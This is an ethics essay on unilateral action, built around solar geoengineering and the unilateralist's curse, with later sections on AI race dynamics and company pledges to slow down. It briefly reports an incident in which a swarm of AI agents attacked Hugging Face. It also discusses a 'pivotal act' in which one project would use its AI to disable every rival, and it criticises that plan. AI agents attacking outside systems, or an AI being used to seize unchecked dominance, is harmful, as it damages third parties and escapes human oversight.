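Oceania can pay for its programme because Smith imagines it as moderately wealthy. The Marshall Islands are a more realistic case, with a strong claim to act but little ability. Smith calls this the permission-capability asymmetry in *Who May Geoengineer II*. The states that suffer most from climate injustice have the strongest permission to spray but lack the money and engineers, while the rich high emitters that have both have the weakest permission.

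Gardiner regards spraying by those rich countries as a form of moral corruption. As Smith explains the charge, they caused the danger and profited from it, and would now reduce it by a method that is convenient for them and risky for others, so that they could keep more of the profits. Smith thinks it would be worse if they claimed to be spraying on behalf of the vulnerable, because they would then be speaking for the people they dominate.

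The charge explains why a rich government deserves no gratitude for spraying, and why it can't use spraying to get out of cutting its emissions. It doesn't show that the residents should refuse the antidote. If the owner is never going to clean the well, some of them might reasonably want it, and it would be odd to deny them it because of his motives. But they can object to his deciding for them. He might also choose the version that suited him best. Smith expects powerful states to choose where they release particles partly to limit their own legal and financial risks, even if other places would do more good for vulnerable countries.

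Smith considers four responses to the asymmetry. People could ban spraying altogether, or stop caring who has permission to spray. He sets both aside because they treat the claims of oppressed peoples as too much trouble to work out. People could also help vulnerable countries develop the skills and equipment to make their own decision. If those countries decided against spraying, their new scientists could work on something else. But some are too small to support such an industry, and rich countries show little interest in paying for one. If only one or two vulnerable countries could spray, the others might disagree with how they did it.

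The fourth response is to delegate the task. Estonia can't defend itself against Russia alone, so it relies on NATO. In the same way, a group of vulnerable states could ask a stronger state or organisation to spray for them. They might delegate only part of the task, for instance by letting the European Union fly the aircraft while they monitor the results themselves.

Smith thinks this would be legitimate only if the agent's incentives matched the interests of the states it acts for. To align them, those states might release the money in stages, insist on independent audits, and decide for themselves whether the programme had met its goals. He doubts that a private company could do the job unless the states owned part of it, because the company would also have to serve its investors. Even then, legitimacy depends on whether spraying is the kind of task a government may delegate. A government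 may hire a firm to build a sea wall, but it would arguably give up its political responsibilities if it paid the consultancy McKinsey to represent it at climate talks.

The vulnerable states must also keep real control of the agent. Smith asks whether the Marshall Islands could control an agent as powerful as SpaceX or the European Union. A large coalition would have a better chance than a single country, particularly if the agent had bound itself under its own laws to follow instructions. The coalition would also need its own experts to tell whether the agent was complying.

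The comparison with NATO leaves out third parties, such as farmers in other countries. When NATO defends Estonia, it mainly fights the invader, but particles sprayed to protect the Marshall Islands may affect people in countries that never joined the coalition. The islands can't authorise an agent to do more than they may do themselves, and the agent's greater strength doesn't give it any further permission.

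The islands' control over their agent would also weaken over time. In the first year, they could dismiss an agent that ignored them and end the programme. Once the risk of termination shock had grown, they would have to keep the agent, however badly it behaved, unless someone else was ready to take over the flights.

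## How far can an actor trust its own judgement that deployment is good?

Before sending up the aircraft, Oceania's president has to judge whether spraying would do more good than harm. Even if she is honest and well advised, she should be worried if twenty governments could have started such a programme and only hers thinks it a good idea.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses a very similar case. Twenty technologically advanced nations can each cool the planet, and each decides separately whether to do so. Nineteen decide against it and one goes ahead. All of them care only about the common good, but each nation's estimate of the value of cooling contains some error, and the nation with the most optimistic estimate determines the outcome. As a result, harmful acts happen too often when any one of several well-meaning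 actors can act alone. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

Economists know a similar problem from auctions. If ten people each guess what a painting is worth, the person with the highest guess wins it and probably pays too much. Such overestimates can do more harm outside auctions. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, but it was a grazier, Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

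The term "unilateralist's curse" sometimes refers to a different problem. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the race to build highly capable AI, uses it for rivals who hurry because each thinks the other is less careful. Such competition could cause trouble even if nobody had misjudged anything, whereas the curse requires only honest mistakes.

### How the numbers work

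In the model, an act has a true value V, which is negative if the act does more harm than good. Each actor's estimate is V plus a random error, and each goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the chance that an error is smaller than x, one actor wrongly goes ahead with a harmful act with probability 1 − F(−V). With N actors whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

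P = 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An actor then goes ahead only if its error is greater than 1. A normal error stays below that 84.13 per cent of the time, so the chance that somebody acts is:

- one actor: 1 − 0.8413 = 0.159, or about 16 per cent
- five actors: 1 − 0.8413^5 = 0.578, or about 58 per cent
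- ten actors: 1 − 0.8413^10 = 0.822, or about 82 per cent

Suppose twenty actors independently estimate the value of an act whose true value is −1. Their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and each actor goes ahead if its estimate is positive. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 97 per cent. The risk grows with the number of actors, even if each is equally careful, because there are more chances for one of them to make a large mistake. If the true value were +1, the act would be wrongly abandoned only if every actor underestimated it by more than 1, which is very unlikely.

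The five could correct for this by requiring an estimate well above zero before going ahead. To bring the risk back to 16 per cent, the probability that all five hold back must be 0.8413, so each must hold back with probability 0.8413^(1/5), or about 0.966. A normal error stays below 1.83 with that probability, and since the estimates centre on −1, each actor should go ahead only if its estimate exceeds −1 + 1.83 = 0.83. Even with this higher threshold, at least one of the five would still go ahead about 99 per cent of the time if the true value were +1.

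A first mover can't simply adopt 0.83, because that figure assumes a true value of −1, and an actor that knew the true value wouldn't need an estimate. Bostrom and colleagues also calculate which threshold gives the best average results when the true value is uncertain, with a distribution centred on zero. That threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four, so even in a small group, each actor should be much more cautious than if it were the only one able to act.

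### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for actors that want to serve the common good and could act, or block an action, alone. Each should become less likely to use that power, by enough that the group would no longer be biased towards acting or blocking if everyone did the same. The paper describes three ways to meet the principle.

An actor can share its evidence and reasoning before it decides. Oceania would have to publish its models, find out which other governments could spray, and take their criticisms seriously. This takes time, and governments may still disagree even with the same facts. Sometimes sharing the evidence would itself cause harm. Scientists who accidentally made an airborne form of HIV couldn't ask the whole world whether to publish the method without revealing that it exists.

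An actor can instead adjust its own estimate without talking to anyone. Oceania's president would suppose that her government was the most optimistic and all the others had decided against spraying, then ask whether spraying still looked worthwhile. Careful bidders at auctions lower their bids for the same reason. But she would need a fair idea of how many other governments could act and how reliable their estimates were, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do this well.

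The remaining way is for an actor to defer to others about what to do, even if it disagrees with them. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest actor decide for everyone, would remove the bias, though nobody would accept it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest more practical rules, such as following existing laws and customs where these prevent people from acting alone. Where there are none, actors could set up a joint procedure. In 1974, American microbiologists paused experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the risks, and they agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following February. Those able to act could also hold a majority vote. If they can't, each could act only if it thinks most of the others would vote in favour.

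Following national law doesn't help with spraying, because the most optimistic country would have the most permissive law. Oceania would need to take part in an international procedure and accept the result even if it still thought the others were wrong.

The table compares several rules on the assumptions used above, for five actors with independent errors.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful act happens (true value −1) | Chance that a good act happens (true value +1) |
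|---|---|---|
| Each acts on any positive estimate | 58% | Over 99% |
| Each acts only on an estimate above 0.83 | 16% | 99% |
| One chosen actor decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| All act on the average of the five estimates | 1% | 99% |
| Any one actor can veto | Under 0.1% | 42% |

Voting and pooling evidence do much better than private caution because they use what all five actors know. A first mover therefore has good reason to consult others, even if it is sure it has allowed generously for its own mistakes.

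It is less clear who should vote. Limiting the vote to states that can spray might skew the result, since some states may never have developed the aircraft because they already thought spraying was a bad idea. Bostrom and colleagues mention this problem and the possibility that everyone affected should vote. They also raise a problem with letting every state that can spray vote. If four countries promise to respect the result and a fifth means to spray whatever happens, it seems unfair for the fifth to influence a decision that binds only the others.

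### When everyone makes the same mistake

Governments' estimates would not be fully independent, because many would rely on the same climate models and the same data from volcanic eruptions. In the model, this weakens the curse. If all five actors made exactly the same error, they would behave like one actor, and the chance of a harmful act would fall from 58 per cent to 16 per cent. If half the variance in each error came from a source that all five shared, the chance would be about 41 per cent.

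But sharing evidence helps less when the actors' errors are correlated. If the errors are independent, acting on the average of the five estimates leads to a harmful act only about 1 per cent of the time. If half the variance is common to all five, the figure rises to about 10 per cent, because averaging can't cancel out a mistake that all the actors have made. So a first mover that finds several governments agreeing with it should check whether they reached that view separately. A reader replying to an essay on the curse describes a population in which 90 per cent of people take their opinions from the same guru. Their agreement adds little evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

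A consistent bias is worse still. Suppose all five actors overestimate the benefit by 1, perhaps because they are desperate for relief from the heat. An act with a true value of −1 then looks neutral on average, so each actor has a 50 per cent chance of going ahead. Averaging their estimates does not reduce that chance. Davis (2020), in the LessWrong post *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, treats bias across a whole community as a separate and harder problem. A first mover would need critics who don't share its hopes as well as more people to make estimates.

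### When one actor can block or undo the act

The curse works in reverse when any one actor can stop something, because one actor's mistake can then block a good act. In a Norse myth, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses, so he has to stay. In the table above, a single veto stops the good act 58 per cent of the time, just as often as the harmful act goes ahead when anyone may act alone.

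Davis applies the same point to censorship. An author who publishes something harmful may have misjudged it, but so may a lone reviewer with the power to suppress it. The curse therefore does not support requiring everyone to agree before anyone sprays, since a lone objector also has reason to ask why the others disagree. Even a formal veto may not stop deployment, in which case the most optimistic actors may still decide. According to one reply to Davis, when a member of the UN Security Council vetoes a plan, another group of countries can often go ahead anyway.

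Being able to undo an act weakens the unilateralist's curse, but Bostrom and colleagues don't think it eliminates the curse. The damage may happen before anyone notices, and actors who disagree may waste effort reversing one another's decisions. The option to stop spraying is most useful in the early years, before termination shock makes stopping dangerous. A programme that starts small and has a fixed end date would therefore give other governments more time to discover the first mover's mistake. Such a programme would help most if someone other than the first mover decided whether to renew it.

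### Do people already correct for the curse?

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay that applies game theory to the HIV example, argues that fully rational actors wouldn't follow their first impressions. A scientist who wants to publish knows that her choice matters only if nobody else publishes. In that case, the others presumably all think publishing is a bad idea, so she should probably stay silent. But if everybody reasons this way, their silence is no evidence of what they think, and she has reason to publish after all. The solution is for each scientist who favours publication to publish only some of the time.

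The essay considers fifteen scientists, each with a 75 per cent chance of judging correctly, who think publishing a harmful paper is as bad as withholding a good one. If publishing is as likely to be good as bad, a rational scientist who favours it should go ahead only about 15 per cent of the time. A harmful paper would then be published about 43 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent if everyone followed their first impression. A majority vote would reduce this to about 2 per cent.

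Formal work gives some support to the idea that well-meaning actors would stick to a cautious rule once they had found a good one. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, considers actors who have the same aims and the same access to evidence but can't communicate. He shows that if they all follow the best rule they could share, none of them can improve the expected outcome by departing from it alone. Real governments are less alike, and one that expects most of the cooling and little of the drought may well prefer a less cautious rule.

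In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but believes society often manages the problem without anyone thinking about it. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually send it on for testing despite possible side effects, because later stages exist to catch them. Similarly, innovators may pursue ideas that most people think worthless, since the market will reject most of the bad ones. Armstrong also doubts that a single city would start a geoengineering project over the world's objections, because governments usually negotiate about such things.

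Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where these safeguards are weak. He lists small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated activities, and new technologies, and gives future AI as an example of all three. Solar geoengineering, untried at scale and barely regulated, seems to be another. His reply is much more reassuring about drug research, where later trials can catch the researcher's mistake, than about spraying, where a government's mistake may not be caught before it affects people.

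### Has acting alone usually turned out well?

Bostrom and colleagues admit that, historically, "it is not at all clear" that following their principle would have made things better. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it would do harm, so if Ellsberg had followed an imagined vote among those officials, he would not have leaked them. In an earlier draft, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), they also accepted that following the principle might have meant Galileo obeying the Church and no longer defending the view that the earth goes round the sun. They called this embarrassing for their argument.

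Another essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, takes the admission as a reason to reject any general rule of conformity. It praises people such as Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who treated a warning of an American missile attack as a false alarm, and Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom. The essay argues that group loyalty, punishment for dissent, and the difficulty of finding a better way to do things already discourage people from acting alone, so another general reason to hold back would mostly slow progress. It says that people who oppose an act should explain what harm it would do.

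Bostrom and colleagues had offered some answers. People may remember those who were right to act alone and forget those who were wrong. Past scholars may also have been so deferential that the curse usefully offset their deference, in which case removing the curse now would help only if scholars have become less deferential. In the 2013 draft, they add that humanity may have been lucky. The many separate decisions to pursue science might amount to one large bet on innovation, and its success so far wouldn't show that it was wise.

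The essay's examples give a first mover limited help, though it is right that conformity would be a bad rule for life in general. The unilateralist's curse depends on people making honest mistakes about what is good for everyone, and the slaveholders who opposed Tubman were not making that kind of mistake. One reader raises the same problem with the examples of Galileo and Ellsberg. Another points out that writing has little effect unless people choose to read it and take it up. Galileo's contemporaries could reject his book, but a farmer has no such choice when someone sprays the sky above him.

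The essay also says that where caution is necessary, people already understand the dangers, and that well-meaning people acting alone are only a small part of the problem. Both claims may be true of weapons, but they are much less true of spraying, because scientists still disagree about how it would affect rain in particular places, and a desperate government might act with good intentions.

A better objection on Oceania's behalf starts from a concern raised in the 2013 draft, that the principle could help groups that are already powerful to work together more closely. If Oceania deferred to a vote among the states able to spray, most of the votes might belong to rich countries whose emissions are drowning it. They might vote against spraying to protect their own interests rather than because they had better evidence, and their refusal would then reveal little about whether spraying was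 good for the world. But Oceania's desire to survive could easily make its own estimates too hopeful. It would do better to consult people with no stake in the emissions, especially those in countries whose rain is at risk, than to trust its own judgement.

### A reason for restraint that ends when doubt ends

The unilateralist's curse gives an actor a reason to doubt its judgement. That reason would disappear if the actor's estimates were perfect, but Kant's objection would remain, because being right doesn't give anyone the authority to bind everyone else.

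*Disagreement, Unilateral Judgment, and Kant's Argument for Rule by Law* compares law to baseball. Players choose their own moves, but the game would be impossible if each of them also had the right to decide which moves were legal. Suppose a runner thinks she reached the base in time and a fielder thinks she didn't. Even if the runner is correct and has the best eyesight on the field, she is acting as the umpire if she simply carries on, and she has no more right to do that than the fielder has.

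Bostrom and colleagues compare their position to Joseph Raz's view that people should normally accept an authority if doing so helps them act on the reasons they already have. If Raz is right, the unilateralist's curse could help to justify a common authority over spraying, since governments would make fewer mistakes by obeying it than by following their own estimates. Kantians wouldn't accept that a body may give orders just because its judgements are more accurate, since they think authority needs a different basis.

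The remedies differ too. In the model, if five states able to spray agree to vote, the chance of a harmful programme falls from 58 per cent to about 3 per cent. The farmer whose rain is at risk benefits greatly, but five governments now decide for him instead of one, and he has no vote in any of them.

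## Does it justify going first that someone else would?

Suppose Oceania consults other governments and decides not to spray. It then learns that a richer country is preparing aircraft for its own programme and cares little about whose rainfall it disrupts. Oceania's president may now think that if someone is going to spray, it should be her. She would start with a small dose, publish the measurements and choose release sites that put the monsoon at less risk. Her rival might never start if the planet were already cooler. Governments that later wrote common rules would probably model them on the existing programme, so they might keep her precautions.

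The fact that someone else would rob an unlocked house doesn't excuse a burglar who robs it first. Oceania has a better argument because it claims that acting will reduce the harm, not just that the harm would happen anyway. Unlike a plea of self-defence, this argument doesn't require an aggressor.

### What Hobbes and Kant allow

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that people in the state of nature have no way to make themselves safe "so reasonable as anticipation", by which he means mastering others, by force or trickery, until nobody left is strong enough to be a danger. Most people might be content with what they have, but some enjoy conquest and take more than their safety requires. The rest can't survive for long if they only defend themselves, so they end up behaving much like the conquerors.

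But Hobbes gives the rival the same permission, and the rival has the same reason to fear Oceania. His laws of nature require people to give up their right to all things when others will do the same, so Oceania can't cite him to justify going first if its rival is ready to negotiate. Spraying first also isn't quite what he had in mind, because it counts as anticipation only if it removes the danger, and it leaves the rival's aircraft in place.

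Under Kant's rule about assurance (6:307), nobody has to respect the possessions of someone who offers no equal assurance. The rule applies between two parties, so a rival that offers no assurance loses its claim to Oceania's restraint, but the farmer, who has no aircraft and has never refused anyone an assurance, keeps his. The rule also covers only the farmer's possessions, not his lungs. And Kant uses the lack of assurance to show that people must leave the state of nature, so anyone who used it only to get ahead there would be leaving out his conclusion.

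### When does going first reduce harm?

Let R be the harm that the rival's deployment would do, and M the harm that one's own would do. The rival deploys with probability p if one waits and with probability q if one goes first. Waiting leads to an expected harm of pR, and going first leads to M + qR. Going first therefore does less expected harm only if:

M < (p − q)R

Suppose a rival's deployment would do 100 units of harm, and the rival is 60% likely to deploy if a developer waits but 30% likely if the developer goes first. Waiting leads to an expected harm of 60. Going first leads to 30 plus the harm the developer does itself, so it lowers the expected total only if the developer's own harm is below 30. A programme that does 20 units of harm brings the total down to 50, but one that does 40 brings it up to 70. A developer therefore can't justify going first just by being more careful than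 its rival. Even if its programme does much less harm than the rival's would, that harm is certain, and causing it doesn't reliably prevent the rival's.

Going first may also speed up the rival, because the rival fears being left behind or learns from the first mover how to do it. If q rises to 0.5, the limit on M falls to 10, and the programme that does 20 units of harm now makes things worse. If q rises to 0.7, even a harmless programme would raise the expected harm from 60 to 70.

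Going first can also change how much harm the rival does. A rival in a hurry may take less care, while one that copies the first mover's safeguards may take more. If R′ is the harm the rival does after someone else has gone first, the limit on M becomes pR − qR′.

| What going first does | p | q | R | R′ | M must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the rival less likely to deploy | 0.6 | 0.3 | 100 | 100 | 30 |
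| Does the same, but also hurries the rival | 0.6 | 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Makes the rival more likely to deploy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 100 | 100 | No value works |
| Changes nothing | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 | No value works |
| Only makes the rival more careful | 1 | 1 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Stops the rival completely | 0.6 | 0 | 100 | – | 60 |

The argument that someone else would deploy anyway works best when the rival is likely to act but would probably hold back if someone else went first. Solar geoengineering may offer such rivals, since a government has less reason to cool a planet that is already cooler, unless it wants a different temperature. People who use the argument often insist that the rival is certain to act. If the rival will deploy whatever anyone else does, going first only adds to the harm, unless it makes the rival more careful.

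The actor that estimates p and q is usually the one that wants to go first, so it may easily misjudge them in its own favour. Two cautious governments can even make each other's fears come true if each sees the other preparing and decides to go first. Estimates also go out of date. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. He left at the end of 1944, after learning that the Germans had given up, but most of his colleagues carried on.

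### George the chemist

Oceania might do less harm than its rival would have done and still be unable to justify its programme to the farmer whose harvest it ruined. If the rival's programme would also have ruined his harvest, Oceania can at least tell him that he is no worse off. But if the rival's programme would have disrupted other people's rain and not his, Oceania has spared them by harming him.

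The British philosopher Bernard Williams raised a related doubt in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973) with the example of George, a chemist with small children and poor health who can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that the research will continue anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no such scruples who will push the work along faster.

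A utilitarian would say that George should obviously take the job. Williams thinks this ignores each person's special responsibility for what he does himself, as opposed to what others will do if he refuses. If George is as responsible for everything he fails to prevent as for what he does, he has to drop his deepest commitments whenever someone else's plans are bad enough. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity.

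Consequentialists reply that George's integrity does not help the people whom the weapons kill. If he could save a thousand of them by taking the job and working slowly, refusing it would keep his conscience clean but let them die. Consequentialists can count his distress as a harm, but it is small compared with those deaths.

That reply is hard to resist, partly because the story has only one job, so if George takes it, the keener man can't. In the terms used above, p is 1 and q is 0. Few first movers can shut out a rival this way, because the rival can usually open another laboratory. George might also change after ten years of salaries and promotions, and then M would rise. A consequentialist can accept both points and tell George to redo the calculation with them included.

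Williams is concerned with George, though, not with the victims. Someone injured by a weapon George designed could accept that the other chemist would have built a worse one. That would answer the charge that George made the world worse, but he would still have injured that person.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of such contests. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. Enmity measures how much each team minds a rival's safe victory. When enmity is 1, a team minds it as much as a disaster.

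If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses the highest level of safety at which the runner-up would gain nothing by skimping on safety to overtake it. This level is the leader's margin in capability divided by the enmity. With a margin of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5.

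Extra teams tend to make the race closer. If capabilities are random and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the leader is ahead by an average of one-third with two teams and one-sixth with five. When enmity is 1, this raises the average chance of disaster from 67 to 83 per cent. The danger can also grow when teams know more about one another's capabilities, because they can see how close the race is.

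Each team in the model responds only to its incentives, so we can't use it to show that a team that is careful by nature should stay out. But anyone who wants to enter a race in order to be the careful one has to explain what will keep them careful when a less careful team catches up.

### Why Anthropic says it builds AI

AI companies make this kind of argument for their own work. A developer that builds and releases a more capable model than any before it can change the situation of people who never agreed to it. It seems fair to call such a developer a first mover, though the companies don't use the term.

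Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, says that AI could cure diseases and could also cause catastrophes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that not building the technology would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that he and his co-founders expected their company to make the overall risk from AI lower than it would have been without them.

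Anthropic publishes safety techniques that its competitors can adopt. When people accept a job there because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He calls this method a "Race to the Top", and says the term doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

In terms of the inequality, this is mainly a claim about R′. OpenAI and Google were already building large models when Anthropic started in 2021, so p and q were both close to 1, and Anthropic had little hope of forestalling them. Its case depends on how much safer its example makes the others. Amodei says the method works better for a company in the lead, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Rivals then build dangerous systems sooner and have less time to learn how to control them.

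Amodei believes that Anthropic's record supports the strategy. That is hard to check, since much of his evidence is his own account of how competitors reacted, and nobody can observe a world without Anthropic. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

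An American lead doesn't by itself stop China from building advanced AI. According to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, Amodei also wants to restrict exports of advanced chips, protect models from theft, and prevent unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The chip restrictions might well lower the chance that China overtakes the United States. But theft and distillation are dangers only because a leading model can help rivals catch up, so both are ways that going first raises q. Amodei could answer that an authoritarian state with advanced AI is less dangerous if democracies have it too. That is plausible, but it supports keeping up with China more clearly than it supports being first.

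### Calls to slow down together

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which Clark prints in full in *Import AI 467*. They warn that AI research may soon become automated, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They say that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace.

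Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, emphasises that the letter asks for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. Amodei signed it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Mowshowitz also quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks the letter is too mild. Soares says that a bridge would be closed at once if experts disagreed about its safety the way they disagree about whether AI will destroy civilisation. The developers would presumably answer that if one of them stopped, a less careful developer would do the work instead.

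Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing even if it knows the other will slow down, so promises are worthless without enforcement. But some developers may prefer to slow down as long as the others do, and may race only because they can't be sure the others will. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and it is close to the problem Kant describes. A developer in an assurance game loses its reason to race once it has good evidence that its rivals are holding back.

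Amodei's September essay proposes a way to get such evidence. He had become convinced that companies must slow down, partly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

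1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised similar access for evaluators, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026).

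Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected calls for an industry slowdown. Mathur (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* that Zuckerberg argued each company can slow its own work when safety requires it. Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months without asking other companies to wait. Zuckerberg added that people won't use agents that ignore their instructions, and that companies are liable for harm their systems cause.

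If Meta could wait for months, competitive pressure can be resisted, and other companies can't use it to excuse every decision to press ahead. But the incentives he describes protect customers better than outsiders. Customers have good reason to avoid an agent that disobeys them, but much less reason to avoid one that obeys them and harms somebody else. Liability helps outsiders only if they can prove who harmed them and the company can afford to pay.

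### What developers have done since October

The companies have continued to compete. In October, Forlini (2026) took Meta's progress as a sign that hope for a coordinated slowdown was over, because coordination fails if one party doesn't comply (*Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*). In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a claim that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.

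On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first and most expensive stage of training its next major model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company was using the time to improve security and alignment while smaller experiments continued. The newsletter Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either the original date or the new one. It accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, because the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

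According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI said in a statement the same day that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a "real competitive cost". The company also said that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and it decided to publish a measure of its models' progress. In the race model, news about capability can make a race more dangerous. A rival deciding whether to wait would find news about safeguards more useful.

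These delays suggest that a leading company can slow down alone for some weeks or months, far short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. He still rejects a halt as neither feasible nor desirable. But he says that Anthropic would stop if it believed that AI couldn't be built safely, and OpenAI says that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. These pledges are stricter than the inequality. If a rival were certain to do 100 units of harm and a company could prevent this by doing 90, the inequality would favour going ahead. A company that kept its pledge would refuse, even though the rival would then do more harm.

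### Stopping everyone else

A first mover that can't get assurances from its rivals might try to prevent any of them from acting. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this kind of intervention a "pivotal act". In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that the first project to build a sufficiently powerful AI would have little time before another project built one that killed everybody. The first project would therefore have to use its AI to stop the others. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI, though he says he wouldn't actually choose this act.

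A pivotal act closely resembles Hobbes's anticipation, since it leaves no other power strong enough to be a danger. It also reduces q to 0, which, with the earlier numbers, raises the limit on M from 30 to 60. Under the inequality, then, the actor that overrides the most people is allowed to do the most harm. M would have to include the damage from attacking data centres around the world, any war that followed, and the chance that the AI itself went wrong.

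Even if M stayed below the limit, one project would dominate everyone else, however good its motives. A project that destroyed its rivals' chips and kept its own AI would not have to obey anyone, whereas the shepherd who takes the traveller to court must obey the judge too.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that a company's plan to shut down its rivals by force does harm long before anyone carries it out. The plan gives rivals a reason to fear the company and to hurry, so it may raise the chance that one of them deploys first. Outsiders become less willing to cooperate with the company, and its own staff may trust one another less because they all work for a project that is prepared to trample on other people.

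Critch also rejects the plan's reasoning. The world may need a way to stop anyone from deploying a catastrophic AI, but that doesn't mean one project has to do it alone. Developers could use what they know to demonstrate the danger, and governments could then regulate the necessary hardware. People who favour a pivotal act doubt that governments would move in time. They may be right, but a company that relies on this doubt must first have tried to persuade governments, and a secret plan to disable everyone else's computers would make them harder to persuade.

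## What is owed to people affected without their consent?

If a first mover needs the farmer's consent before it sprays the stratosphere, it presumably also needs the consent of everyone else whose weather might change, which it will never get. If it can proceed without the farmer's consent, it may still owe him something else.

Under the Oxford Principles, a widely cited set of standards for geoengineering, researchers should notify and consult the people their work affects and "ideally obtain" their prior informed consent. Wong notes in *Consenting to Geoengineering* that people want consent for two reasons: it might make a decision legitimate, or it might make it permissible to put a particular person at risk. He focuses on legitimacy and discusses three kinds of consent.

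### What would count as agreeing?

Explicit consent, the kind a surgeon needs before operating, would require the farmer to learn about the programme, understand it and agree to it. Wong thinks this is practically impossible for spraying. There are too many people to ask, and those not yet born can't answer. Nobody can properly inform the farmer while scientists are unsure how spraying would affect his rain. And his agreement would hardly be voluntary if he would get the same weather whether he agreed or refused.

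Implied consent is inferred from the risks people accept elsewhere. If a farmer rides in crowded buses and handles pesticides, and spraying is no more dangerous, perhaps he has already accepted that much risk. This comparison requires a common scale of risk, which doesn't help when nobody knows the probabilities. It also assumes that people who take a risk in the market would accept it outside the market, and would keep accepting it later. Experts could then declare that the farmer had consented without ever speaking to him.

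Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under certain conditions, for instance if they were fully rational and choosing fair rules. It is easy to obtain because no one has to actually agree. But Wong observes that if the fairness of the conditions already justifies the decision, appealing to consent may be redundant. People also reasonably disagree about what a good life is, so they may not accept the same conditions.

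Wong argues that many critics of geoengineering assume that explicit consent is required because they favour participatory democracy, in which decisions are legitimate when the people subject to them take part. Someone who prefers representative government may be satisfied if a legitimate institution represents everyone affected and respects their moral rights. Wong doesn't choose between the two views. His correction is fair, since it means spraying could be legitimate without everyone's explicit consent, but it doesn't help a first mover much. No institution yet represents both Oceania and the farmer, so Oceania would have to claim that the farmer would accept a hypothetical institution and that this institution would approve its plans.

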